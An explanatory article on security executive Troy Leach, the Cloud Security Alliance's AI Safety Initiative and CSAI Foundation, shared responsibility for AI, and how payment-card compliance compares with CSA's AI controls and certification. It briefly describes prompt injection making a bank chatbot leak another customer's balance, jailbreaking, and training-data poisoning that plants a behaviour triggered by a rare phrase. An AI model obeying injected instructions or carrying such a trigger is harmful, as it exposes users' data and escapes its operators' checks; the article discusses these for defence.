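# Troy Leach on AI security and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative

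## Troy Leach's career and his part in CSA's AI Safety Initiative

Troy Leach is a cybersecurity executive who has spent most of his career in industry bodies that write security standards. He worked for fifteen years at the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets the rules for protecting payment card data. In 2022 he joined the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services and AI. In September 2026 CSA named him Executive Director of the CSAI Foundation, its separate non-profit for AI security and safety. His public statements on AI are mostly about who is responsible for which safeguard, how to specify and check safeguards, and which risks companies should handle first.

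Leach's few statements on AI security consist of some slide decks, an interview, a guest article, press comments and a survey report he co-wrote. CSA has published far more on AI than he has, usually without his name on it, and a CSA document is not by itself evidence of what he thinks.

### Payment cards

Five card companies (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) founded the PCI SSC in September 2006 to manage the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), their common requirements for protecting card data. The founding announcement, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), promised one technical standard and one set of audit procedures for all five brands, to cut the cost and time of compliance. The council also certifies the assessors who inspect companies against the standard and the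 vendors who scan their networks for weaknesses. Merchants, banks and payment processors can join, comment on drafts and elect a board of advisors, but the five founders own and govern the council equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. Each brand enforces the standard through its own compliance programme, which it kept when the council was founded.

Leach was at American Express when the council launched, after data security and business jobs in technology, financial services and hospitality. In *Troy Leach Says Farewell to PCI SSC*, the council's executive director, Johnson (2022), called him a key driver of its formation and a member of its first technical working group. Terrapinn's conference biography, *Troy Leach* (2025), lists him as that group's first chairperson, a role the council's notice does not mention. Soon after the launch, the council hired Leach as Technical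 Director, its second employee.

He later became Chief Technology Officer. Johnson credits him with an essential role in creating the assessor and scanning-vendor programmes, and says his stewardship helped the council grow from one standard to fifteen. The Terrapinn biography gives him more credit, stating that he oversaw all standards development for more than fifteen years. Johnson's account is probably safer, because by the time Leach left in January 2022, his job was market intelligence and stakeholder engagement.

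Leach gave the fullest early statement of his views in February 2014, in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, after a run of data breaches at American retailers had drawn the attention of Congress. In *Statement of Troy Leach*, Leach (2014) argued that no single technology could secure card data. His main example was the EMV chip, now common on bank cards. He wrote that it was very good at stopping counterfeit cards in shops, but that it could not have kept malware out of the retailers' systems and did little for online purchases. He also wrote that standards were "only tools, and not solutions" without trained people, good processes and tested products, which was why the council trained assessors and published lists of approved equipment.

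Leach also told the senators that a government standard would probably be less effective and less nimble than the industry's own. He cited a 1995 law in which Congress had told agencies to rely on private standards where they could. Government could help, he said, by pursuing criminals, increasing penalties and simplifying the laws on breach notification. The council he represented stood to lose most from a government standard. It revised its own standards every three years, which is not clearly nimble, although Leach pointed to the guidance and updates it issued in between. He testified again a month later, before the House Financial Services Committee (2014).

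### The move to CSA

Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, launched the organisation in 2009 to promote good security practice in cloud computing, where a company runs its software and stores its data on someone else's machines. Volunteers from member companies, governments and universities write much of its published guidance. CSA also offers training courses, professional certificates and a scheme for assessing service providers. Its corporate members include cloud companies, their customers and firms that sell security products. CSA had 110 local chapters by the end of 2023.

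Leach joined CSA in March 2022 as an adviser, with the title Security Executive in Residence. Five months later, CSA announced that he had joined full-time as Chief Strategy Officer. His role covered corporate strategy, financial services, payments, cryptocurrency and related government work. The announcement did not mention AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 the Terrapinn biography listed AI among the technologies whose security frameworks he promoted.

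### The AI Safety Initiative

The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) launched the AI Safety Initiative on 12 December 2023, in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other governments, universities and a range of industries also took part. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, the most in any of its programmes up to then. They worked in four groups:

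- AI Technology and Risk
- AI Governance and Compliance
- AI Controls
- AI Organizational Responsibilities

The initiative planned to write guidelines and templates, offer them free to organisations of any size, and later add professional credentials and certification for companies. It focused first on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Other organizations were already working on AI security when CSA launched its initiative. Mackie (2023) noted in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort* that the White House had issued an executive order on AI in October, and that British and American security agencies had published guidelines for secure AI development in November. CSA had itself published a paper on ChatGPT that August. The paper described how attackers could use the chatbot for phishing and writing malicious code, and how they could manipulate it with hostile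 instructions, known as prompt injection. It left detailed guidance on using such tools securely to a sequel.

As those subjects suggest, CSA mostly used "AI safety" to mean helping companies deploy AI securely, ethically and in line with regulation. Among AI researchers, the phrase often refers to preventing harm from a system's own behaviour, including loss of human control. CSA aspired to this wider meaning too, and said it was structuring its safeguards for current systems to help prepare for "much more powerful AI systems". On an early web page, *AI Safety Initiative*, it also promised work on the ethical and social effects of advances over the following several years, and said it aimed to complement governments' assurance programmes with a degree of industry self-regulation. Leach had told the Senate something similar in 2014, but CSA had normally worked this way long before he arrived,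 and no evidence links the wording to him.

Leach's part in the initiative is unclear. CSA's launch announcement named Caleb Sima, a security industry veteran, as chair, and quoted him along with the director of CISA and security executives from Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. It does not mention Leach. In the Techstrong TV interview *Jim Reavis CEO and Co-founder of Cloud Security Alliance*, Reavis said that "we" had started the initiative in much the same way as CSA itself.

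Other people also hold named posts around the initiative. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* lists two CSA researchers, Josh Buker and Ryan Gifford, as leaders and outside specialists such as Ken Huang as co-chairs. CSA's *AI Safety Initiative Non-Profit Leadership Council* names Tima Soni of the United Nations' computing centre and Mark Orsi of the Global Resilience Federation as chairs of an outside council that oversees the initiative's activities. ClearTech Loop's podcast episode *The CSA AI Safety Initiative with George Finney* introduces Finney, the security chief of the University of Texas System, as co-chair of CSA's AI Safety Council.

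As CSA's Chief Strategy Officer, Leach supported its research and education programmes generally. He also presented the AI Safety Initiative to outsiders, giving it a slide in a keynote on protecting regulated data (Leach, 2023). No source lists him as a founder or chair of the initiative.

### The CSAI Foundation

In March 2026, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) moved this work into a new charitable non-profit, the CSAI Foundation. By then the initiative had produced more than thirty white papers, a professional certificate, a catalogue of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix, and a certification scheme for organisations. CSA said it created a separate body to speed up and expand the work, and because it thought the main source of risk was shifting from AI models to AI agents, systems that take actions on someone's behalf. An agent needs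 an identity, permissions, coordination with other agents, and monitoring while it runs. CSA calls these layers the "agentic control plane", and the foundation's mission for 2026 is to secure them.

The foundation began with six programmes:

- an AI Risk Observatory, which monitors agents in use and the flaws found in them
- Agentic Best Practices, with guidance on agents' identities, permissions and payments
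- education and professional credentials
- CxOtrust, a forum for senior executives at companies that use AI
- Global Assurance and Trust, which certifies organisations
- Future Forward Initiatives, for experimental work, including certification of agents themselves

Some of this went well beyond what CSA could yet do. At the launch, CSA spoke of running a numbering authority for agentic AI, a body that assigns official identifiers to newly found software flaws. It won authorisation within weeks, but at first only for flaws in its own software tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

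The programme closest to AI safety as researchers use the term is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, an extension of the AI Controls Matrix. It covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large-scale, irreversible harm to society. The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes a plan for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security to write a set of controls, test them in pilot audits of real systems during 2027 and publish the result that December. CSA wants to concentrate on what auditors can test in systems already in use. That should keep the controls concrete, but a pilot audit can show only that an auditor is able to check a safeguard. It is much harder to establish whether the safeguard would work in a catastrophe that has never happened. Two other CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the project.

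Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supported the CSAI Foundation's launch, funds the annex. It is one of four "Vanguard" members, which the foundation describes as "underwriting the mission". The other three, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, sell security products.

CSA calls the foundation independent, and it is a separate charity, but some of its members work on guidance closely related to what they sell. Rubrik, whose business includes data backup and recovery, is the lead benefactor of a seventh programme, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which covers protecting and recovering data when agents go wrong. Qualys, which sells tools for finding and managing software vulnerabilities, collaborated on a foundation paper about managing them, one of several that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in August. Zscaler sells security products based on zero trust, the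 principle that no user or device gets access without verification, and its head of AI security said the company was bringing its "zero trust perspective" to the foundation's standards.

There are decent reasons to involve such companies. They see attacks every day, employ people who can write usable guidance, and help fund work that CSA gives away. CSA also put the Qualys paper through open peer review, and a philanthropic funder rather than a vendor is paying for the annex. The more likely danger is that emphasis will slowly shift towards problems for which a member already has a product. Nothing published so far shows that this has happened. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) includes neither the sums involved nor any rule limiting a member's say over guidance in its own line of business, and an outsider would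 need both to judge the claim of independence. Leach knows this arrangement well from the PCI SSC, which was owned by card companies with a direct interest in its standards.

His appointment as Executive Director followed in mid-September. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body*, reports that Reavis called it a promotion and said Leach's understanding of how standards change with technology would be valuable for autonomous systems. Leach said that safeguards succeed when the people affected work together on outcomes that are "technically sound, operationally practical, and worthy of public trust". He said the foundation could turn that cooperation, and charitable giving, into research and help with "other practical cybersecurity needs". In the comments Lagonsin quotes, he did not mention catastrophic risk or set out any change of direction.

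It is not quite clear which jobs he now holds. Lagonsin describes him as "currently Chief Strategy Officer" and the appointment as an expansion of his role, and does not mention a successor. In October 2026 his profile on CSA's website, *Troy Leach*, still listed him as Chief Strategy Officer and left out the foundation post. He may well hold both jobs, or the profile may be out of date.

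## Dividing responsibility for AI between provider and customer

Leach treats generative AI as a new layer of cloud service, with security duties that the provider and customer can divide as they do for other cloud services. When companies first moved their systems to the cloud, many did not know whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach. The industry settled on the shared responsibility model, a written division of security duties between the two. In the usual split, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), the provider secures the hardware and infrastructure, and the customer secures its own data, user identities, settings and applications.

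### The 2023 keynote

Leach presented this idea in a keynote at the Qualys Security Conference, held in Orlando, Florida, on 8 and 9 November 2023. He probably spoke on 9 November, because the agenda Qualys published for 8 November does not include him. The AI Safety Initiative formally launched about a month later, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) had appointed the initiative's chair in July, and Leach's slides already listed its planned publications.

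Leach's slides, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Mariner Guide to Protecting Regulated Data in Cloud and AI*, have a nautical theme. Leach, a scuba diver, compared generative AI to uncharted water and subtitled the guide "Why it can't be completed and how we will write it". In a 2023 Techstrong TV interview about the talk, *Navigating Uncharted Technological Waters with Troy Leach*, he compared the ocean's unexplored depths to the potential of cloud and AI and the worries about them.

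On one slide he took three ideas "from the 2009 Cloud Security Alliance archives": a layered model of the cloud, shared responsibility, and controls frameworks. All three appear in the security guidance that the Cloud Security Alliance (2009) published that December. It sorts cloud services into layers:

- **Infrastructure as a service:** the customer rents computing power and storage, and installs its own operating systems and applications.
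- **Platform as a service:** the provider also runs the operating systems, and the customer builds an application on top.
- **Software as a service:** the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as web-based email.

The lower down this stack the provider stops, the more security work the customer has to do. The customer then lists the safeguards each side has in place and compares the list with a catalogue of controls or a standard such as PCI DSS. For each gap, it decides whether to fix the problem, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else.

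Leach asked where generative AI fits into this scheme. He left open on his slide whether a given product is software as a service or an application in its own right, and whether the large language model behind it is public or private. He also predicted that cloud infrastructure companies would dominate the supply of language models and that software sold as a service would use such models almost everywhere. Both predictions support the comparison with cloud services, because a company would then get much of its AI from the kind of supplier it already deals with. The Cloud Security Alliance had already made the comparison in a July 2023 article that sorted generative AI applications into the same layers.

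The keynote's most detailed slide on AI has nine security questions under three headings.

- **Pre-training.** How can a developer train a model to resist jailbreaking (tricking it into ignoring its limits), distillation attacks (copying it by training another model on its answers) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in its training data)? How can a company limit what others infer from sensitive data, and how much of it third parties keep? How much should it invest in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, and in preventing abuse of the deployed model?
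- **Prompt engineering.** How will the model react to role-playing, to users' instructions and to the system message, the standing instructions from whoever runs the application? How can a company limit output formats that steer the answer? What should it choose for the temperature, which sets how random the answers are, and for their maximum length?
- **Untraining and guardrails.** How can anyone remove part of a dataset? How can a company be sure that its input classifiers, which screen what users type, are effective? What limits should it put on the answers?

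Leach did not say which questions are for the provider and which are for the customer, although a shared responsibility model has to settle this. Some are easy to assign. A customer that builds its own application can usually write the system message and set the temperature. Only the model's developer can decide what goes into the original training data, and even the developer will struggle to remove something the model has already learned.

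Leach also listed threats "already in the wild": phishing, polymorphic code (malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection), FraudGPT and WormGPT (chatbots marketed to criminals), reconnaissance, prompt injection, data poisoning and exposed sensitive data. The list includes no incidents or figures, and it mixes criminals' use of AI with attacks on a company's own AI. That distinction affects how responsibility is divided, because the provider and the customer can each do something about prompt injection and data poisoning, but a company faces AI-written phishing emails whether or not it has bought any AI, so no contract with an AI provider will deal with them.

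Near the end of the talk, Leach turned the shared responsibility model into a checklist. Before a dive, scuba divers check each other's buoyancy device, weights, releases and air, and then make a final check. Leach's "AI Pre-Dive Buddy Check" has six questions:

- Has the company accounted for the environment?
- Is the shared responsibility model appropriate for its use?
- Is it prepared to respond to an issue?
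- Does it check the most vital controls often?
- Are all business units, partners and the assessor ready?
- Has it implemented the right technology correctly?

These are sensible questions, but a company could answer yes to all of them without much evidence. The question about shared responsibility is probably the most useful, because someone has to find the provider's written division of duties and compare it with what the company plans to do.

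### Laboratory safety levels

In one slide, Leach looked beyond current products and noted that computing power and training data were growing exponentially, leading to new capabilities. He wrote that AI safety needed new practices, "possibly adapted from Bio Lab Safety Levels".

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and standard good practice is enough. Each higher level adds safeguards, such as restricted entry, protective cabinets and controlled airflow. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, which cause severe and often fatal disease, and staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer would need stronger safeguards before training or releasing a more dangerous model. Anthropic adopted such a scheme in September 2023, two months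 before the keynote, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the biosafety levels.

Leach did not propose any levels or say who should assign them. Assigning them is harder for AI than for microbes, because a laboratory usually knows what an organism does before deciding where to handle it, whereas a developer may learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. The suggestion also fits poorly with the rest of the talk. A bank that buys a chatbot cannot contain a dangerous model that another company has trained and sells to thousands of customers, so most of the duty to contain it would have to stay with the developer.

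### The 2025 talk on service providers

Leach returned to shared responsibility in October 2025, at the PCI SSC's Europe Community Meeting in Amsterdam. He spoke with Bruno Kovacs, who heads security standards for card payments at the French card scheme Cartes Bancaires, and Ted Tanner, a consultant at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In *It's Not You, It's Us*, they rejected an "old model" in which companies and their providers "point fingers when compliance fails". They instead described "joint accountability", which they said Appendix A of PCI DSS version 4 creates. Their slides do not mention AI, but the method would work for an AI provider too.

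They recommended that a company:

- align its purchasing, IT and security teams with its PCI objectives
- learn how each provider divides the duties, which many providers publish in CSA's STAR Registry
- write its own matrix of responsibilities for each cloud service it uses
- settle unclear points with the provider one to one, and fix any problems in the contract
- ask for a way to test whether the provider can keep the service running, and plan how to leave
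- monitor controls continuously and correct any drift from the agreed settings

Cartes Bancaires supplied the case study. Its platform puts payment cards onto digital devices and services and handles tens of thousands of enrolments a day. When the platform moved to the cloud, several outside companies shared the work and Cartes Bancaires lost some oversight. It worried about depending on one cloud provider and about the reach of foreign law, and it saw the shared encryption service as a "black box". AWS (2026) announced that Cartes Bancaires later approved an AWS payment encryption service, but it is unclear from the talk which service the platform used.

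"Joint accountability" overstates what the payment standard requires. Appendix A1, the main part of the appendix that concerns cloud providers, gives duties to the provider alone. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a provider with many customers on shared systems must keep their environments separate, test the separation at least every six months with simulated attacks, and help investigate incidents. According to the Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1*, the appendix does not apply to providers that run a single common platform and manage all the access and infrastructure themselves, which may well describe some finished AI applications.

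Shared responsibility comes from other parts of the standard, which require a company to record which requirements each provider manages, which it manages itself and which they share. The provider must supply this information on request. The customer still carries most of the risk, because it fails any requirement that a provider handles for it and fails to meet. CSA's 2009 guidance was blunter, stating that a company can transfer responsibility "but not necessarily accountability".

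The speakers also advised companies to make more use of their cloud providers' security tools. This may be good advice for a company with a small security team, but it also suits AWS and could increase the dependence that worried Cartes Bancaires.

### A bank's chatbot

The division of duties between provider and customer depends on how the customer gets its AI. In a hypothetical example that is not Leach's, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions can buy a finished application, build its own on a model provider's programming interface, or run a model on its own servers. Microsoft publishes a similar three-way split for its Copilot assistant, its Azure AI platform and models that customers bring themselves.

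| Duty | Finished application | Model provider's interface | Bank's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The vendor secures the service. The bank decides who may use it and which records it can reach. | The provider secures the model. The bank builds the login and protects its access key. | The bank controls access to the servers, the model and the application. |
| Data retention | The vendor stores the chats. The bank negotiates how long it keeps them. | The bank manages its own logs. The contract limits what the provider keeps. | The bank stores and deletes everything. |
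| Input filtering | The vendor builds the filters. The bank adjusts the settings and tests the result. | The provider may screen for general misuse. The bank adds filters for its own risks. | The bank chooses, installs and tests all the filters. |
| Model updates | The vendor decides when to update. The bank needs notice and time to retest. | The provider releases and retires versions. The bank tests each one before switching. | The bank decides whether and when to update. |

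Suppose a customer types her card number into the chat. With the finished application, the number goes straight to the vendor, and perhaps on to another company that supplies the vendor's model. The bank can ask the vendor to delete the number but can't delete it itself. If the bank has built its own application, it can detect the number and remove it before it reaches the model provider. If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the number never leaves the bank, but the bank has to find it in its own logs. PCI DSS requires a procedure for card numbers that turn up in unexpected places, including how to delete them and trace how they got there. The bank needs that procedure in all three cases, and with the finished application it will need the vendor's help to follow it.

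A bank that runs the model itself has the most control and the most work. According to Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a customer running its own model on rented servers has to protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and make sure nobody tampers with them during installation. The cloud company is generally not responsible for flaws in a model the customer chose.

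### Duties between the parties

Most tasks in the bank example have a clear owner, but responsibility for the model's behaviour is harder to assign. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the argument that usually follows, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the application team cites the model's limits. Each may be partly right. A matrix with one column for the provider and one for the customer does not cover this dispute, because three or four companies may be involved and the bank may have a contract with only one of them.

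More detailed frameworks can help, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which divides AI into five layers, including the AI platform and the supply chain behind the model. But a company can only take on duties it knows how to carry out. Although a provider can promise to filter known attacks and respond quickly to new ones, it cannot honestly promise that its model will never follow a hostile instruction. Someone has to bear that remaining risk, so the contract should specify who pays for the damage as well as who runs the filter.

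### Checking a provider's model

The 2009 guidance warned of "tremendous potential for misguided decisions" unless providers disclosed their controls and customers knew which ones they needed. Independent audits partly solve this problem for ordinary cloud services. AWS, for example, gives its customers an attestation that an outside assessor has checked it against PCI DSS, and a summary of the duties they still have. A similar audit of an AI provider could check who has access to its servers and whether it deletes prompts on time.

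A customer such as a bank can test the model itself by sending it thousands of prompts, including attacks, and counting the failures. This is worth doing, especially with the bank's own data and filters in place, but the results apply only to the prompts it tried and the version it tested. Testing from outside does not reveal what was in the training data. An attacker who poisoned that data might have planted a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. If the bank ran the model on its own servers, it could test more freely and confirm that the files match the developer's release, but it would still have to rely on the developer's account of the training.

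To get better evidence, the customer can negotiate for the results of the developer's own tests, permission to run its own attacks on the system, and notice before the model changes. A small bank may not have the leverage to get these terms from a large AI company. Leach and his fellow speakers recommended resolving such problems through one-to-one discussions, which a national card scheme can arrange more easily than most of its members can.

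## Applying payment card standards to AI security

A company that buys AI needs someone to decide what evidence the provider should give, and someone to check it. The payment card industry built a system for doing both, and Leach helped run it. CSA's scheme for AI has many of the same parts. Leach compared the two in a September 2025 interview with Malone (2025) for *The AI Exchange*, a series on the PCI SSC's blog.

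### How PCI DSS works

PCI DSS applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The process has roughly five steps.

1. The business finds out where card numbers enter, cross and leave its systems. Those systems, and any others that could affect their security, are the scope of the assessment.
2. It applies the standard's twelve main requirements to everything in scope. They cover matters such as access control, encryption, network testing and written policies, and each divides into smaller requirements that an assessor can test.
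3. A smaller merchant usually checks itself with a self-assessment questionnaire. A large one normally has a Qualified Security Assessor inspect its documents and settings, interview its staff and write a report.
4. If the business has systems that face the internet, an Approved Scanning Vendor usually probes them for known weaknesses at least every three months. The business fixes the serious ones and the vendor scans again.
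5. The business signs a statement of compliance for its acquirer (the bank that processes its card payments) or for the card companies. Merchants must do this every year, as a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee noted at a 2009 hearing.

The PCI SSC does not enforce its standards. In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee's *Safeguarding Consumers' Financial Data* (2015), Leach said that the council does not order merchants to comply or audit them, and that a merchant agrees with its acquirer or a card company on how often it needs an assessment. The pressure to comply comes from contracts. A merchant cannot take cards without an acquirer, and the card companies hold acquirers responsible for their merchants' compliance. The card companies can fine the acquirer, which can pass the cost on to the merchant, and in the worst case the merchant can no longer take cards.

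### Leach's testimony on the standard's record

The American retailer Target passed its annual PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Within months, thieves had robbed the company of the details of more than 40 million cards and other information about as many as 70 million more people. Senator Mark Kirk asked Leach in writing whether PCI DSS could be the best standard if a company might stop meeting it "the minute auditors walk out the door".

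Leach replied that companies had to treat compliance as "business as usual" rather than a yearly event. He wrote that merchants that had passed an assessment generally fell out of compliance only by choosing to make insecure changes. He compared the controls to a lock, which is no good if you forget to lock it. He also cited a Verizon report that had found many companies still preparing for one annual assessment.

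This is a reasonable account of what a yearly check can achieve, but it leaves out the possibility that the assessor missed something. Leach's prepared statement was harder to accept, because he argued that malware could get into a retailer's systems only if some other safeguard in the council's standards had failed. According to Dark Reading's *House subcommittee hearing highlights rift between retailers, credit card firms over PCI*, Visa's head of fraud control, Joseph Majka, had told a House subcommittee much the same. He said that no fully compliant organisation had ever suffered a breach, although he added that no standard could guarantee security. No breach can count as evidence against the standard if every breach is taken to show that the company was not complying.

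Better evidence would compare breaches at compliant companies with breaches at similar non-compliant ones. Leach told the senators that the controls improved a company's chances of avoiding a breach and limiting the damage, but he gave no figures for this or for how many companies complied. He acknowledged that small businesses remained vulnerable because they lacked the IT staff and money to follow industry standards.

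Senator Elizabeth Warren was more interested in who makes companies adopt a safeguard. The United States was years behind Europe on chip cards with PINs, and she asked why the country should leave standards to "organizations like yours". Leach pointed to American fraud monitoring, which he described as the best in the world, and to cheaper technologies such as tokenization, which replaces a card number with a substitute useless to thieves. When she asked again about chips and PINs, he said the question was "probably not for a standards body like myself". He was right about the council's powers, but his answer weakened his argument against government standards, because the council could not make companies adopt a change that he and most of the other witnesses had just endorsed. Warren suggested that government pressure might be necessary.

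### CSA's controls, questionnaire and registry

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is CSA's equivalent of the twelve requirements. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the original (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Seventeen of the domains come from CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already uses it can extend its existing controls. The new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls against threats such as poisoned models, prompt injection and theft of model weights. CSA's guidance assigns work to five kinds of organisation: model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which connect models to other services. This is more detailed than the usual split between a provider and its customer.

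CSA also compares the matrix with other frameworks. Bregkou reports the share of CSA's controls that have a full equivalent, or "no gap", in each one. The share is 59% for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but only 20% for the EU AI Act and 7% for the AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These percentages don't measure how much of the EU AI Act a company will satisfy by following the matrix, though they are easy to misread that way.

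A company reports on its controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025). The questionnaire now has 320 questions about whether the company meets each control, with space for reasons and evidence. The company then publishes its answers in the STAR Registry, where customers can read them.

STAR for AI, the certification scheme built on these answers, has two levels. At Level 1 the company assesses itself, and it can earn an extra badge by putting its answers through Valid-AI-ted, a CSA tool that uses AI to score them. Level 2 adds an outside audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The audit can build on ISO/IEC 42001, the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or both, or on SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service provider. Every Level 2 company must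 also get its questionnaire through Valid-AI-ted.

Level 2 was weaker when CSA launched it in November 2025. A company then needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. An outsider had checked how the company managed AI, but the evidence on CSA's own controls came mostly from the company itself. The ISO/IEC 42001 route now includes assessment of the additional AI and cloud controls, according to CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. CSA's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor, not the company, to submit the certification.

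| | PCI DSS | CSA's scheme for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Twelve main requirements for systems that handle card data | 247 control objectives for AI systems |
| Self-assessment | Questionnaire, mostly for smaller merchants | AI-CAIQ, at both levels |
| Outside check | Qualified assessors and scanning vendors | Auditors, at Level 2 only |
| Public record | Lists of approved assessors and products | Companies' own assessments, in the STAR Registry |
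| Enforcement | Contracts with acquirers and card companies | None, unless a customer demands a listing |

Leach has publicly promoted only part of this scheme. In the interview, he explained the questionnaire, the registry and Valid-AI-ted and referred to CSA's "AI frameworks", but did not name the matrix or STAR for AI. He also recommended the registry in his Amsterdam talk. Bregkou credits the matrix to a CSA working group and the wider research community. The text of the controls and the design of the two levels are best treated as CSA's work rather than Leach's.

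### What Leach took from payment cards

Leach told Malone that CSA's questionnaire was much like the PCI one. The formats are similar because a company answers questions about itself in both. But a merchant's answers go to a bank that can act on them, while CSA's participants publish theirs.

Valid-AI-ted is meant to make those published answers more dependable. Leach said it reviewed questionnaires "for accuracy of completion", and suggested that AI could improve payment compliance in the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) called Valid-AI-ted a "quality check". According to SecurityBrief UK, it scores every answer and sends the company a private report on its strengths and weaknesses. Reavis (2025) announced in *Valid-AI-ted* that CSA members can resubmit as often as they like, and other companies up to ten times.

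This should produce fuller answers, and some companies will fix a weak control after the tool flags it. Others may just improve the wording, which the tool can't distinguish from a real fix. Leach was also excited about using AI to write "compliance narratives", the explanations that go with this kind of evidence. If one language model drafts the answers and another scores them, a company could earn a badge without anyone checking closely whether the answers are true.

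Leach's most ambitious idea was continuous validation. Assessors now review diagrams of how card data flows and interview staff at length. He thought AI could check the documentation constantly and flag changes as they happened, to keep companies compliant between assessments. This is a better answer to Senator Kirk than the one Leach gave in 2014, when he could only urge merchants to keep their controls working.

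Leach spoke of AI checking documentation, which can be complete and up to date but still wrong. Reavis wants the registry to draw on system settings and audit logs, so that customers could see a provider's status day by day. Such evidence would be much harder to fake, but Reavis presented this as a long-term aim, and Valid-AI-ted checked questionnaires when it launched.

Leach also saw standardisation in two protocols for AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to connect to software and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them communicate with one another. He called the protocols "universally accepted", an overstatement for such new technology, and said they would make companies less dependent on one supplier and make governance clearer. He compared them to PCI DSS as a common foundation, but they are a different kind of standard. PCI DSS sets out what a company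 must protect, whereas MCP sets out how an agent makes requests, so an agent with far too much access can still comply with it. A shared protocol does help security by letting a company log and restrict all its agents' requests at the same point.

### From a control to a registry entry

Suppose online shops buy an AI agent from a payments company to handle refunds. The agent has to find each purchase and refund the card used, but it does not need to see full card numbers.

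The relevant control in CSA's matrix is IAM-18, "Agent Access Restriction". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) limits an agent to the tools and plugins its task requires, in line with least privilege. PCI DSS requirement 7.2.5 sets a similar rule for all accounts that software uses, and it became mandatory after 31 March 2025, according to WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges are assigned*. A companion rule requires the company to review that access periodically and have management confirm that it is still appropriate.

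To meet IAM-18, the company lists the agent's tools, ranks them by risk and gives each an owner. It decides on two tools. One looks up an order and returns the last four digits of the card, and the other requests a refund to that card. To meet a related control, IAM-12, the company gives the agent its own identity, so the logs show which actions the agent took.

The company then fills in the questionnaire. In a good answer, it would name the two tools, state that neither returns a full card number, and explain who approves changes and how often someone reviews the agent's access. Valid-AI-ted should score that answer higher than a yes with the comment that "all agents follow least privilege", from which a customer would learn almost nothing. If the whole questionnaire scores high enough, the company gets its badge, and the registry shows the answers alongside it.

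The entry is evidence that the company has made a specific public statement about its agent, and that an automated reviewer found its answers good enough overall. This has some value because a shop can compare an answer with a competitor's, ask for proof or write it into a contract. A false answer could also get the company into legal trouble. Jessica Rich, then of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record that materially misleading statements about data security can count as deception under American law.

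But a Level 1 entry does not prove that the agent's access is restricted. The Cloud Security Alliance has described an agent that needed only one kind of lookup but could read an entire customer table, because it had kept the broad access it received during a two-week pilot. If the refund agent had the same problem, the company could describe the design honestly and score well, yet be wrong about the agent's actual access. A PCI assessor would examine the account's real permissions as well as the policy, and a Level 2 auditor might too. Even then, the entry would not show that the company complies with PCI DSS, or that the agent refunds the right people.

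### Contracts, scope and updates

PCI DSS is enforceable because five card companies control the payment networks that almost every shop needs. Nobody has similar control over access to AI, so CSA depends on customers to require compliance. If a bank makes a STAR for AI listing a condition of purchase, the provider is bound by contract to the scheme, much as a merchant is to PCI DSS. This works only if enough large buyers insist on it. Reavis promised large buyers a guide to using Valid-AI-ted scores in their tenders.

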